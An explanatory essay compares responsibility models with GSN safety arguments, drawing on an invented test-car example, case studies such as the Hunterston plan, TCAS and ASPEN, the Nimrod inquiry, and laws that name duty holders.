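Feakins and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since developed sketches and templates for them. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, also discuss safety cases. None of these company policies and research proposals gives an outside regulator the power to reject a model because the argument in its safety case is weak.

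The United Nations rules of June 2026 require a safety case for self-driving cars. For general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the developer then has to assess and reduce that risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require a safety case for this purpose, so a developer can meet these duties without drawing a GSN diagram.

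Developers also publish safety claims without the material an outsider would need to check them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes five types of claim and the evidence each requires. For example, a reviewer checking a comparison between a trained model and its base model needs the base model, training details, the evaluation software and the reward model, which scores the model's answers during training. Developers almost never release the last two.

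## Comparing the two kinds of diagram and using them together

A safety argument for the test car contains the claim that the driver brakes within 1.5 seconds of a warning. A responsibility model of the same car shows the driver with the task of braking. The two diagrams describe the same situation, but one can be right while the other is wrong.

| | Responsibility model | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
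| Boxes | Actors, occurrences and resources | Claims and evidence, with their context and assumptions |
| Main link | "Is responsible for", labelled with the sense of responsibility | "Is supported by" |
| Shape | A network, which may contain loops | Branches below a top claim, without loops |
| Typical errors | A task that is unassigned, duplicated or given to the wrong actor | A false claim, missing evidence or a step that does not follow |
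| Direction in time | Forward when planned, backward after an accident | Mostly forward, towards a decision to use the system |
| Main readers | People who hold the roles, their managers, accident investigators | Regulators and independent assessors |

Suppose the company gives every task to a competent person with enough time to do it. Its responsibility model has no gaps, but the car is still unsafe if it takes 40 metres to stop when it should take 25. Conversely, the safety argument may be correct only because this year's drivers are conscientious. If the company later hires less careful drivers, the argument will no longer be correct, and nobody will be responsible for noticing.

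### What translation loses

To turn the model into an argument that the car will stop, an engineer would have to add evidence about how drivers behave, which the model does not contain. The arrow from the driver to "reacting to the warning" most naturally translates into the claim "The driver is responsible for reacting to the warning". This is true even if the driver is asleep, so it does not support the claim that the car will stop.

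Turning the argument into a model does not work either. The company's argument adds the reaction and braking distances and compares the total with the warning distance. A model can show who ran the reaction tests and who wrote the brake report, but it has no link to show that several facts together establish another, so it leaves out the calculation.

Loops are another obstacle, because GSN forbids them but people often depend on each other. For example, the driver relies on the company to say whether the braking is on, and the company relies on the driver to report faults.

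A GSN goal can hold any sentence, so an engineer could type the whole responsibility model into an argument, but the model's structure would be lost. Actors such as the driver would appear only as words within sentences, so software that searches for overloaded actors could not find them.

### Goals with owners

Sommerville's notation comes closest to combining the two diagrams. He drew consequential responsibilities, his term for taking the blame or credit, as goals so that engineers could compare them with a dependability case. A dependability case is an argument, based on claims and evidence, that a system is dependable. The engineers check whether the goals in the case match the goals the responsible people think they have. If they differ, either the case needs more work or the organisation has a weakness in how it has assigned responsibilities.

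The hospital with the inaccurate bed database shows how this could help. A dependability case for the database would probably claim that it shows the correct number of free beds. The nurses who updated it sometimes had the goal of keeping a bed for a patient they knew. An assessor who asked them about their goals could have learned that the claim was false, however well the software worked.

Sommerville's diagrams are still not safety arguments. He breaks goals into sub-goals without asking the modeller to explain why the sub-goals are enough. The evidence in his diagrams, such as a visitors' log, helps an authority judge whether someone did the job. It mostly accumulates while the system is running, but a regulator needs evidence before the system goes into use.

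A safety case could borrow Sommerville's idea of a separate authority for each goal. He adds that these authorities must know about their role and have enough information to judge. In the test-car company, a brake engineer could judge the claim about stopping distance and a safety officer the claim about the driver's attention.

### One encounter with a pedestrian

Some invented figures show what each diagram contributes. Suppose the test car meets a pedestrian with its automatic emergency braking on. The warning fails 1 per cent of the time, the driver fails to react to a warning 10 per cent of the time, and the braking fails 5 per cent of the time. The car hits the pedestrian if the braking fails and either the warning or the driver fails too. If the failures are independent,

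collision risk = 0.05 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.55%

If the driver fails to react 40 per cent of the time instead,

collision risk = 0.05 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.60) ≈ 2.0%

The risk has nearly quadrupled, although nothing about the car has changed.

The safety argument assumes that the driver stays attentive, so it looks the same whether the true figure is 10 or 40 per cent. The responsibility model contains no percentages, but it prompts the team to ask who has to keep the driver attentive. The driver is partly responsible, but somebody also has to limit the length of shifts, watch the videos from the car and stop a driver who keeps looking at a phone.

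By using both diagrams, the company can turn a vague assumption into a measurable requirement that someone is responsible for checking. Suppose it tolerates a collision risk of 1 per cent per encounter, which would be far too high on a real road. Solving the equation for the driver's miss rate gives a maximum of about 19 per cent of warnings. The company can then replace "the driver stays attentive" with "the driver misses no more than 19 per cent of warnings", and name a manager to measure the miss rate and halt the test drives if it is higher.

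The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI systems with bodies, such as robots, warns against combining evidence without considering common causes of failure. Suppose the warning and the braking use the same camera, and the braking fails whenever the warning does. In 1 per cent of encounters, both fail and the car hits the pedestrian. In another 4 per cent, only the braking fails, and the driver misses a tenth of the warnings. The total risk of a collision is then 1.4 per cent, more than twice the original figure. A responsibility model could help the team notice this dependence, because both systems would have arrows to the same camera.

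The driver's attention may also depend on whether the braking is on. Suppose drivers miss 10 per cent of warnings when the braking is off, but 40 per cent when it is on because they relax. Switching the braking on then reduces the risk from 10.9 to 2.0 per cent. That is a large improvement, about fivefold, but the company would have expected a twentyfold improvement if it had ignored the change in behaviour.

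### Four ways to join the diagrams

The company can connect its responsibility model to its safety argument in four ways:

| Use of the model | Addition to the test car's safety argument |
|---|---|
| As evidence | A solution that refers to the responsibility model |
| As context | A note on the top claim: "with the roles in responsibility model, version 3" |
| As a claim | A goal: "Every task that affects the risk of a collision has a suitable holder, who carries it out" |
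| As a source of owners | A name on each claim and assumption, such as "the driver stays attentive (owner: head of test drives)" |

Ryan and colleagues propose using the model as evidence. They compare it to a hazard log, which shows that engineers have looked for technical failures and decided how to manage them. The company does not have to restructure its argument, and the reviewer can see which gaps remain. However, a busy reviewer may accept the model without studying it. The model also shows only that the team has thought about responsibilities, so the company needs separate records to show that the head of test drives watches the videos.

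*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the top claim identify the "authority structure", along with the versions of the system and the AI model, the tools and the operating conditions. If the responsibility model is part of the context, the claim covers the car only while those roles are in place. When Uber removed the second employee from its cars before the Tempe crash, a safety case with this context would no longer have applied, and Uber would have had to revise it. But authors do not have to argue for a context, so if the responsibility model is wrong, the whole argument rests on a false description. The company must also revise the case after reorganisations, though less often if the responsibility model lists posts instead of people.

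Treating the assignment of roles as a claim exposes it to more scrutiny. After analysing the Tempe crash, Ryan Conmy and colleagues drafted a GSN argument. Its top claim is that the developer has identified, as far as possible, the roles connected with each risk and has reduced their contribution to an acceptable level. The sub-claims cover identifying the roles, determining what each contributes to each risk, and managing those contributions. Conmy and colleagues also suggest a claim about risk that one role passes to another, as when a late warning leaves the driver to prevent the collision.

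A reviewer can challenge such claims and refuse approval if the evidence is weak. However, supporting the claims takes a lot of work. A system with 12 roles and 20 risks has 240 pairs of role and risk to consider, and the roles may affect one another. Ryan Conmy and colleagues therefore accept a less thorough analysis if the system could cause only minor injuries. Their bow-tie diagram of the crash missed some roles, and other existing methods of safety analysis may do so too, so a developer would struggle to show that its list of roles is complete.

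### A trial of named owners

Kimio Kuramitsu of Yokohama National University tested the idea of naming an owner for every element. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) describes two years of work on ASPEN, an online service where students write and submit computer programs. Kuramitsu owned the service, one firm developed it, another operated it, and an instructor from a different institution represented the users. They shared a GSN diagram in software that recorded who had written each element. Anyone could object to a claim under their own name, and a claim that drew no objections counted as approved by everyone.

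This worked well between the developer and the operator. The developer claimed that students would never lose their submitted programs, because the system stored them in a repository. The operator objected that the repository had no backups. By then there was no time to change the storage, so the operator agreed to make regular backups. The operator raised nine objections before the service opened, and the diagram eventually grew from 4 elements to 134. The participants needed only about an hour of training in GSN, but collecting evidence took a lot of effort.

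The operator's own claims received less scrutiny. One was that the operator could add servers if traffic increased. The operator had never tested this with real traffic, but the others trusted an engineer with more than ten years of experience. Then the system went down during a class. The operator first suspected the developer's software, and took three weeks to discover that traffic had overloaded the servers. An assumption attached to the top claim was also wrong. It was that 100 students would work from home, with at most five online at once, but about 40 students in a classroom used the system at the same time.

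The names had some effect after the failure. The operator asked the instructor to stop students from logging on together, but the instructor insisted on the extra servers that the operator had promised in the diagram. The names did not prevent the failure, however, because nobody who reviewed the operator's claim knew enough to dispute it. This is a single study of a service that was not safety-critical, and Kuramitsu evaluated his own method. But a claim could easily go undisputed in the same way at the test-car company if its managers trust the supplier of the warning system.

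The company should name owners for its assumptions first, since GSN does not require evidence for them. The head of test drives could own the assumption about the driver's attention, and a safety officer outside the test team could judge whether it holds. Adding the model to the top claim's context is also worthwhile because it takes little work. The company should reserve detailed claims about roles for risks that could kill someone, such as hitting a pedestrian.

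### PRAISE, an ethical argument without duties

Some people are affected by a system but have no task in it. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) includes them in a GSN template called PRAISE. The template's top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

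A PRAISE argument has to show, in three separate arguments, that the system benefits people, does not cause them unjustified harm and respects their autonomy. For example, people near a malfunctioning robo-taxi should be able to stop or avoid it. Each of the three produces a table showing how the system affects different groups. A fourth argument, about justice, uses the tables to show whether the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed. A fifth, about transparency, provides the information people need to check the others.

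The argument about justice proceeds in three steps:

1. The author looks for unacceptable combinations of roles. Pedestrians should not bear a risk without any benefit, for instance, and taxi drivers who may lose their jobs should receive some benefit or compensation.
2. The author checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities, as a robo-taxi service might if disabled people could not use it.
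3. Experts and representatives of the affected groups adjust the plan until they can all accept it. An independent person, such as an ethicist, helps to prevent the most powerful groups from dominating.

Porter and colleagues deliberately leave responsibility out of PRAISE. They consider it a complex subject that needs its own methods, especially from law, and expect a separate argument about responsibility to connect to theirs. Their robo-taxi example shows why that connection would be useful. Among the possible adjustments, the local council agrees to publish data on air quality and to reconsider the service if the air gets worse. Taxi drivers receive compensation, perhaps through retraining, but Porter and colleagues do not specify who must provide it. A responsibility model would show this as a duty with no actor assigned to it.

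Unlike the other two diagrams, PRAISE would address whether the test drives are fair to the people they put at risk. Pedestrians on the route bear a risk while the company develops its product, and any benefit to them may be years away. The safety driver is paid, but could end up in court after an accident. Under PRAISE, the company would have to change the plan or compensate these people before it could claim that the test drives are ethically acceptable.

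This standard is demanding and hard to apply. There are no agreed measures for psychological harm or loss of privacy, and Porter and colleagues illustrate the template only with an imagined service. They also leave open how far the standard should extend, for example to the miners who supply the raw materials or to future generations.

### The two diagrams in court

Ryan and colleagues describe two uses of a safety case. Before an accident, it explains who has to reduce which risks. Afterwards, lawyers use it to find out where the risk arose and who failed to deal with it. In a negligence case, the court may also consult industry standards, published guidance and expert witnesses to determine what the company had to do. A company that can show that it assessed the risks and followed good practice has a strong defence if liability depends on fault, but not against a claim of strict liability.

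Suppose the test car kills a pedestrian while the driver is looking at a phone. The safety case assumes that the driver stays attentive, so the family's lawyer can argue that the company knew how much depended on the driver's attention. The responsibility model shows that the head of test drives had to review the videos from the car. If there is no record of reviews, the company failed to do what it had considered necessary. The court would not have to treat this internal task as a legal duty, but might consider it good evidence of what was reasonable.

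The safety argument can also protect staff. If a safety officer challenged the assumption about attention, a GSN diagram can preserve that challenge even if the team rejected it, and the officer could later point to the record. The company should therefore keep dated copies of both diagrams, so that the court can distinguish what people knew before the crash from what they added later.

A company that expects lawyers to read its diagrams may also draw them to protect itself. It could make the driver solely responsible for staying attentive and leave out its own duty to check, which would create a liability sink before any accident. A reviewer with both diagrams might notice this. If a large part of the safety argument depends on an assumption about the driver, and nobody else in the responsibility model has a related task, the company should explain why.

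### Laws that name duty holders

Some British laws already require both a safety argument and a named duty holder. The operator of an offshore oil platform must submit a safety case and follow the arrangements it describes. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, each high-rise residential building in England has a "principal accountable person", usually the owner or a management company, who must prepare a safety case report on the risks of fire and structural failure.

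The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibilities for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. An "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. A person who must be ready to take over is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but loses this immunity if they ignore a request to take over for too long. The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information about safety.

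The Law Commissions' 2022 report, which led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case, but the Act leaves the details to regulations. In 2025 the government planned pilot services from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, most of the duties are not yet in operation in late 2026. They would also do little for the test car's driver, because the immunity applies only to vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving.

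For general-purpose AI, the closest equivalent is the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to explain in a report why a model's risks are acceptable, and under what conditions this justification would no longer hold. They also agree to assign responsibility within the company for managing the risks, and for overseeing, supporting and independently checking that work.

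The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows the European Commission to enforce the duties of general-purpose AI developers, including through fines, from August 2026. The code's justification resembles a safety argument, and its division of responsibilities could be drawn as a responsibility model. But the code does not require developers to name an owner for each assumption in the justification, so a company could comply and still have nobody in charge of an assumption like the one about the test car's driver.

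### Extending the method to general-purpose models

Ryan and colleagues limit their notation to physical systems in which AI has a specific purpose. They leave out general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, although they think the problem of many hands may affect these too and that their method could be extended to them.

The York notation is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it links an AI system to a particular task, and people use such a model for thousands of tasks. A practical solution would be to draw a separate diagram for each important use, such as summarising patient records, and reuse the part that shows how the developer trained and tested the model.

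A hospital could then treat the developer's safety argument as it would any other supplier's. If the developer assumes that a doctor checks every summary, the hospital has to name the doctors and give them time to do it. Although the developer cannot draw diagrams for uses it does not know about, it can state what it expects of every customer and make someone responsible for finding out whether customers comply.

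Misuse requires another change. A planned responsibility model mostly contains people who are supposed to make the system work, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model also has to consider attackers. The team could include attackers as possible causes of harm and then ask who has to stop them. Stopping them is especially difficult if the developer publishes the AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. People can then run the AI model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them or withdraw it, so the safety argument must not rely on monitoring.

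The diagrams would also have to cover decisions made before training. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a new model design that improves performance but makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Suppose a research team chooses this design, while a safety team plans to detect dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning. A responsibility model would show that the safety team depends on readable reasoning, which the research team has no duty to preserve. The safety argument would show which claims lose their evidence under the new design. The company needs to know both before training, when it can still easily choose another design. Feakins and colleagues oppose separate safety cases for individual stages such as pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

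A general-purpose AI model may also help to produce the safety case. Ryan and colleagues mention that engineers may use such models to write code or review safety data. If an AI reviews the data, the responsibility model should show it as an actor with that task, and a person should own each claim that depends on the review. That person needs enough time and knowledge to check the AI's work. Otherwise they will probably accept its conclusions, as ASPEN's instructor accepted the operator's claim about the servers.

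## What studies and inquiries show about whether the diagrams work

People who had helped develop the notation carried out the early case studies of responsibility modelling. Simpson saw this as a weakness, because the developers of a method usually have the most success with it. For his 2017 thesis, he therefore compared his own models with outside evidence and also asked beginners to draw models. Accident inquiries provide some of the most detailed evidence on safety cases, though they show how a safety case can fail and not how often.

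### Flood and emergency plans

In *Responsibility Modelling for Civil Emergency Planning*, Sommerville, Storer and Lock (2008) explain why they tried the diagrams on plans for floods and other emergencies. Nobody can predict an emergency in detail, so planners mostly write down what each agency should do and leave the agency to decide how. For example, a weather agency reports the rainfall, an environment agency predicts the flooding, the police evacuate residents, and the local council shelters them. The plans the researchers reviewed were mainly text, and in a long text, one agency's mistaken assumption about another can go unnoticed until an exercise or a real emergency.

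In their flood model, no one was assigned to collect information about the evacuees. This seems to have been a real gap and not just a mistake in the diagram, since Simpson reports that the information was missing when an emergency occurred. The study shows that drawing a plan can reveal such a gap, but not that planners find more gaps by drawing diagrams than by reading the text carefully.

### The Hunterston nuclear plan

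Simpson modelled the emergency plan for the area around the Hunterston nuclear power stations in western Scotland. The plan, dated March 2006, has over 100 pages and lists 16 agencies. He had no special knowledge of nuclear power or emergency planning. He drew a small model for each relevant chapter and combined these into a single model with more than 50 elements.

He noticed some problems while drawing the model, and his software found others. He then checked whether the authors of the plan had dealt with them by 2015:

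| Problem in the 2006 plan | How Simpson found it | Situation in the 2015 plan |
|---|---|---|
| The plan leaves out neighbouring health boards and some councils, which may have to help | By inspection | More of them receive the plan |
| The Ministry of Defence has to help monitor radiation, but nobody has to contact it | By inspection | The ministry is no longer in the plan |
| Nobody has to dispose of evacuees' contaminated clothes or provide showers and clean clothes | With software | The council's social work department is in charge of the centres for evacuees, but the details are still unclear |
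| Only the site's emergency controller or a deputy can declare the emergency that sets the plan in motion | With software | No change |

The first two rows are good evidence that the model identified real problems, because the planners changed both. But they made those changes in their ordinary revisions, so they may not have needed a diagram to find the problems.

Some of the software's warnings were false alarms. With the limit set at three responsibilities, the software listed five actors as overloaded. The police had nine responsibilities, which could be a real problem. The site's emergency controller was also listed, but would carry out most of the tasks one after another.

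Simpson also compared his model with 26 unpublished diagrams that InDeED, the research project behind the flood and election studies, had made of the same plan. He looked at them only after finishing his own. The two versions broadly agreed, although InDeED's contained more detail, such as the different ways the coastguard could contact ships. But both relied on the same document, so their agreement does not show that either describes what the agencies would do in an emergency.

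Emergency exercises are a better test of that. InDeED's researchers had watched two at Hunterston, one simulating a spill of radioactive waste and the other a fire and a gas leak. Most of the problems concerned communication. The nuclear inspectorate's phone lines were down, and agencies in the same control room passed messages on carbon paper. Traffic restrictions came so late that a passenger train went through the simulated radioactive gas. When the organisers announced that an employee had died, the power station became a crime scene, and the police had to secure it while helping to get it repaired.

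The model had predicted almost none of this. The plan described what the agencies should tell each other but not how, so the model contained no phone lines or radios. Simpson's notation also has no way to mark two duties as incompatible, such as preserving a crime scene and repairing it. The exercises did not test the centres for evacuees or simulate the controller being incapacitated, so they could not confirm the problems the model did predict.

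Simpson then simulated both exercises with his software. For the fire, he disabled the site operator, whose staff had been hard to reach. The software predicted that the operator's support centre would not open and that residents might not receive warnings, but the observers had reported neither problem. For the spill, he disabled two tasks that required access to the site, because storm damage had blocked the main road. This had almost no effect on the model, although in reality the police would probably have had more to do. Simpson concludes that simulations and exercises reveal different weaknesses. That may be true, but no exercise has yet tested whether the software's predictions are right.

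### Collision warnings in aircraft

For his second case study, Simpson modelled the use of TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, tells them to climb or descend. He first based the model on the international manual, then revised it after studying 11 mid-air collisions that each killed at least 100 people.

While drawing the first version, he found a contradiction in the manual without needing any software. One chapter tells pilots to inform air traffic control after they have responded to a TCAS instruction. Another tells them to do so immediately if the instruction conflicts with the controller's. A pilot who follows the first chapter may leave the assigned altitude while the controller still believes everything is normal.

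Simpson showed the revised model to an air traffic controller with ten years' experience and a pilot with fifteen. They understood most of it after a short introduction and found it broadly accurate, but they corrected several points:

- The model gave each of the two pilots fixed tasks, whereas in practice they share some tasks and can swap roles.
- It left out the message that tells the controller when the pilots have finished the manoeuvre.
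- It did not show that pilots also use the TCAS display to plan ahead, for example by slowing down if they see many aircraft waiting to land.

The 203-page manual hardly mentions this last use, so a team that draws its model only from official documents can miss an important part of how people work. The test-car company should ask its drivers what they use the warning system for, because a driver who treats silence as proof that the road is clear is relying on the system in a way its designers may not have intended.

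The automatic checks were less useful. The software listed TCAS as overloaded, although engineers had designed it to track many aircraft at once. It also listed the pilot flying the aircraft. The controller agreed that this pilot probably had too many responsibilities, but doubted that it would affect the response to a warning. The pilot considered the five seconds allowed for a response "quite a long time". A count of responsibilities cannot show that an instruction to climb or descend can even make the work easier, because the pilots can ignore almost everything else until they have carried it out.

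Two interviews are not enough to establish how accurate the model is. People who do not fully understand a notation may also overlook mistakes in the diagram, as Simpson acknowledges. He suggests putting deliberate errors into a model to see whether experts notice them. The test-car company could do the same before a review, for instance by giving the driver's task to the wrong person in one copy of the diagram. If none of the reviewers objected, their approval of the real diagram would be weak evidence that it was accurate.

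### Seven people model the same system

Simpson also asked seven computing science postgraduates to model a system for arranging meetings. None had used responsibility modelling before. They received a short tutorial and a three-page description of the system, drew their diagrams in their own time and then explained them in interviews.

All seven students finished, and most could use the basic symbols, but their diagrams ranged from 7 elements to more than 50. All the diagrams included the person who calls the meeting and the people who attend, but only three included the scheduling software as an actor. One of the others gave some of the work to a human administrator instead. Two students never used the arrow for holding a responsibility, and a third believed it could not be combined with the arrow for taking part in the work.

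The differences matter for calculations, because the overload and criticality results depend on the diagram's level of detail. Leaving out the software is an even more serious problem for AI. If the test-car company's model omits the warning system, nobody can use it to find out what happens when the warning is late.

Simpson concludes that beginners can use the method reasonably effectively, but the study supports this only in that most of the diagrams matched what the students said they wanted to show. He did not measure whether the diagrams were accurate or whether other people could understand them, or compare the method with another. He also left some features of the full notation, such as a way to express alternatives, out of the students' tutorial to keep it simple. A company could reduce the risk of depending on one person's view by asking two people to draw the model separately and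 then discussing the differences.

Ryan and colleagues report that experts responded favourably to the York version of the notation, and they call for a formal study with practitioners and a trial on a real safety case. A trial would provide stronger evidence than expert opinion if it recorded how many gaps the team found, how many it closed, and how long the work took.

### How to test a safety case

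*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis*, a review of existing research, divides the question of whether safety cases work into three parts. Researchers must first establish which needs a safety case should meet, then explain how writing one helps to meet them, and choose suitable methods for testing whether it does.

A safety case for the test car might prevent unsafe drives if the company writes down its assumption that the driver stays attentive, a reviewer questions it, and the company then installs an attention monitor. Researchers could study each step separately. To test GSN, for example, they could give one group of reviewers a flawed argument as a diagram, give another group the same argument as prose, and count the flaws each group finds.

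Showing that reviewers do better with a GSN diagram would not show that GSN makes cars safer, because the company might ignore what the reviewers found. Comparing accident rates would be more direct, but serious accidents are rare, and companies that write good safety cases may also be more careful in other ways.

The quality of the safety cases would also affect the result. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes current practice as mixed, with many more examples of ineffective use than of good use. If so, a study of typical safety cases could find little benefit even if well-made ones would help.

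### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and discussed them again in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

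BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, drew up a safety case for the aircraft with a project team from the Ministry of Defence. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The company and the project team had good reason to consider the risk of fire, because fuel could reach pipes heated to 400 degrees and earlier Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s.

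They still missed the danger. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, which destroyed the aircraft, was among them. Army Technology reports that Baber, who led the ministry's project team, told an inquiry into the deaths that the analysis had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system there.

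Haddon-Cave found that the engineers and crews at the Nimrods' base had taken no part in preparing the safety case, and that very few knew about it. The people who prepared it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They approved the supposedly finished safety case during a slide presentation.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He made this judgement with hindsight, and the ministry would still have had to repair or ground the aircraft to prevent the loss. But it implies that he blamed the way people had produced this safety case, not safety cases in general. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", write them itself, give front-line staff a major part in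 the work, and make them short and easy to understand.

Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard complaints similar to those about the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave quotes a railway inspector who told that inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. But both inquiries began with an accident, so they cannot show how often a safety case has led someone to fix a dangerous fault before it killed anyone.

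The Nimrod safety case is weak evidence against GSN, since a prose document produced in the same way would probably have missed the fire hazard too. Haddon-Cave nevertheless complained in his speech that people who draw the diagrams start from the conclusion that the system is safe, so they may look only for evidence that supports it. He also complained that the diagrams can become so large that they impress people who don't understand them. The first complaint is less serious if reviewers use the notation for counter-arguments that the GSN standard has included since 2021, but somebody still has to look for the counter-evidence.

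### Who was responsible for the Nimrod safety case

The Review gave BAE Systems "substantial responsibility" for the failure of the safety case. It also assigned a share to QinetiQ, the independent adviser, according to the extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Bruxelles2 (2009), a defence news site, reports that the Review held about ten people responsible, five from the ministry and five from industry, including two four-star generals. The government accepted that it had failed in its duty, according to a statement on WiredGov.

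Haddon-Cave judged individuals by what one could reasonably have expected of them at the time, given their "rank, roles and responsibilities" (quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*). This is close to the York approach, in which investigators establish people's roles before they consider blame. It also led him to judge people well beyond those nearest to the accident, whereas the report on the Tempe crash named no managers.

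BAE Systems had to analyse the hazards, the ministry's team had to check the analysis, and QinetiQ had to give independent advice. The ministry's team delegated the management of the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and did not read BAE's reports carefully. A responsibility model drawn in 2001 with only the three organisations in it might have looked complete, but it would not have revealed these failings. To find out whether the team was doing its job, someone would have had to ask for its written comments on the reports.

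### Warning signs in a diagram

A safety case started at the end of a project comes too late to influence the design. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* points out that its writers are by then also under pressure to show that the system is safe, which makes them more likely to overlook evidence that it is not. A reviewer should therefore ask for earlier versions of the diagram and for a decision that changed because of them. If the test-car company decided to switch off the braking in March and drew both diagrams in June, it probably drew them to justify that decision. For an old system, a late start is unavoidable. Haddon-Cave reports that John McDermid and Tim Kelly recommend looking for hazards that are still poorly controlled instead of reconstructing the safety case that someone should have written decades ago.

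Some roles exist only on paper because the holder lacks the authority or resources to carry them out. In the TCAS model, the pilot had to ensure a safe flight, but could not do so without controllers, working equipment and other pilots. Such a broad duty needs to be broken down into more specific tasks, each assigned to someone who can carry it out. The reviewer can ask role holders what they would do if something went wrong tomorrow. Those who could only report the problem to someone else may lack the authority their role requires.

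Another bad sign is that most of the remedies depend on the operator, as they did on the clinician using the diabetes tool. The reviewer can count how many of the measures that reduce risk the operator has to carry out, and then check whether the operator could do so in an emergency. The Nimrod's crew could not have put out the fire, because it started where they could not reach it. Giving them the task of fighting fires would have filled a gap in a diagram without making anyone safer.

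Diagrams also become outdated. By the time of the accident, the Nimrods were ageing, flying more missions and staying in service longer than planned. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old aircraft often described them as designed, without considering their age. The test-car company should check its diagrams whenever it changes the software, the route or the drivers' shifts. The reviewer should not rely on a diagram that is older than the latest change or that the drivers have never seen. The drivers are likely to be the first to notice when a diagram no longer matches their work.

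Finally, a large and colourful diagram may hide that nobody has challenged it. Kelly, whose thesis set out the method for GSN, warns that the number of boxes does not measure an argument's quality, and that criticising assumptions takes different skills from writing a safety case. The reviewer could ask the authors which part of the argument they trust least, because authors who cannot name a weak point have probably not looked for one. For the test car, a good answer would be the assumption that the driver stays attentive.
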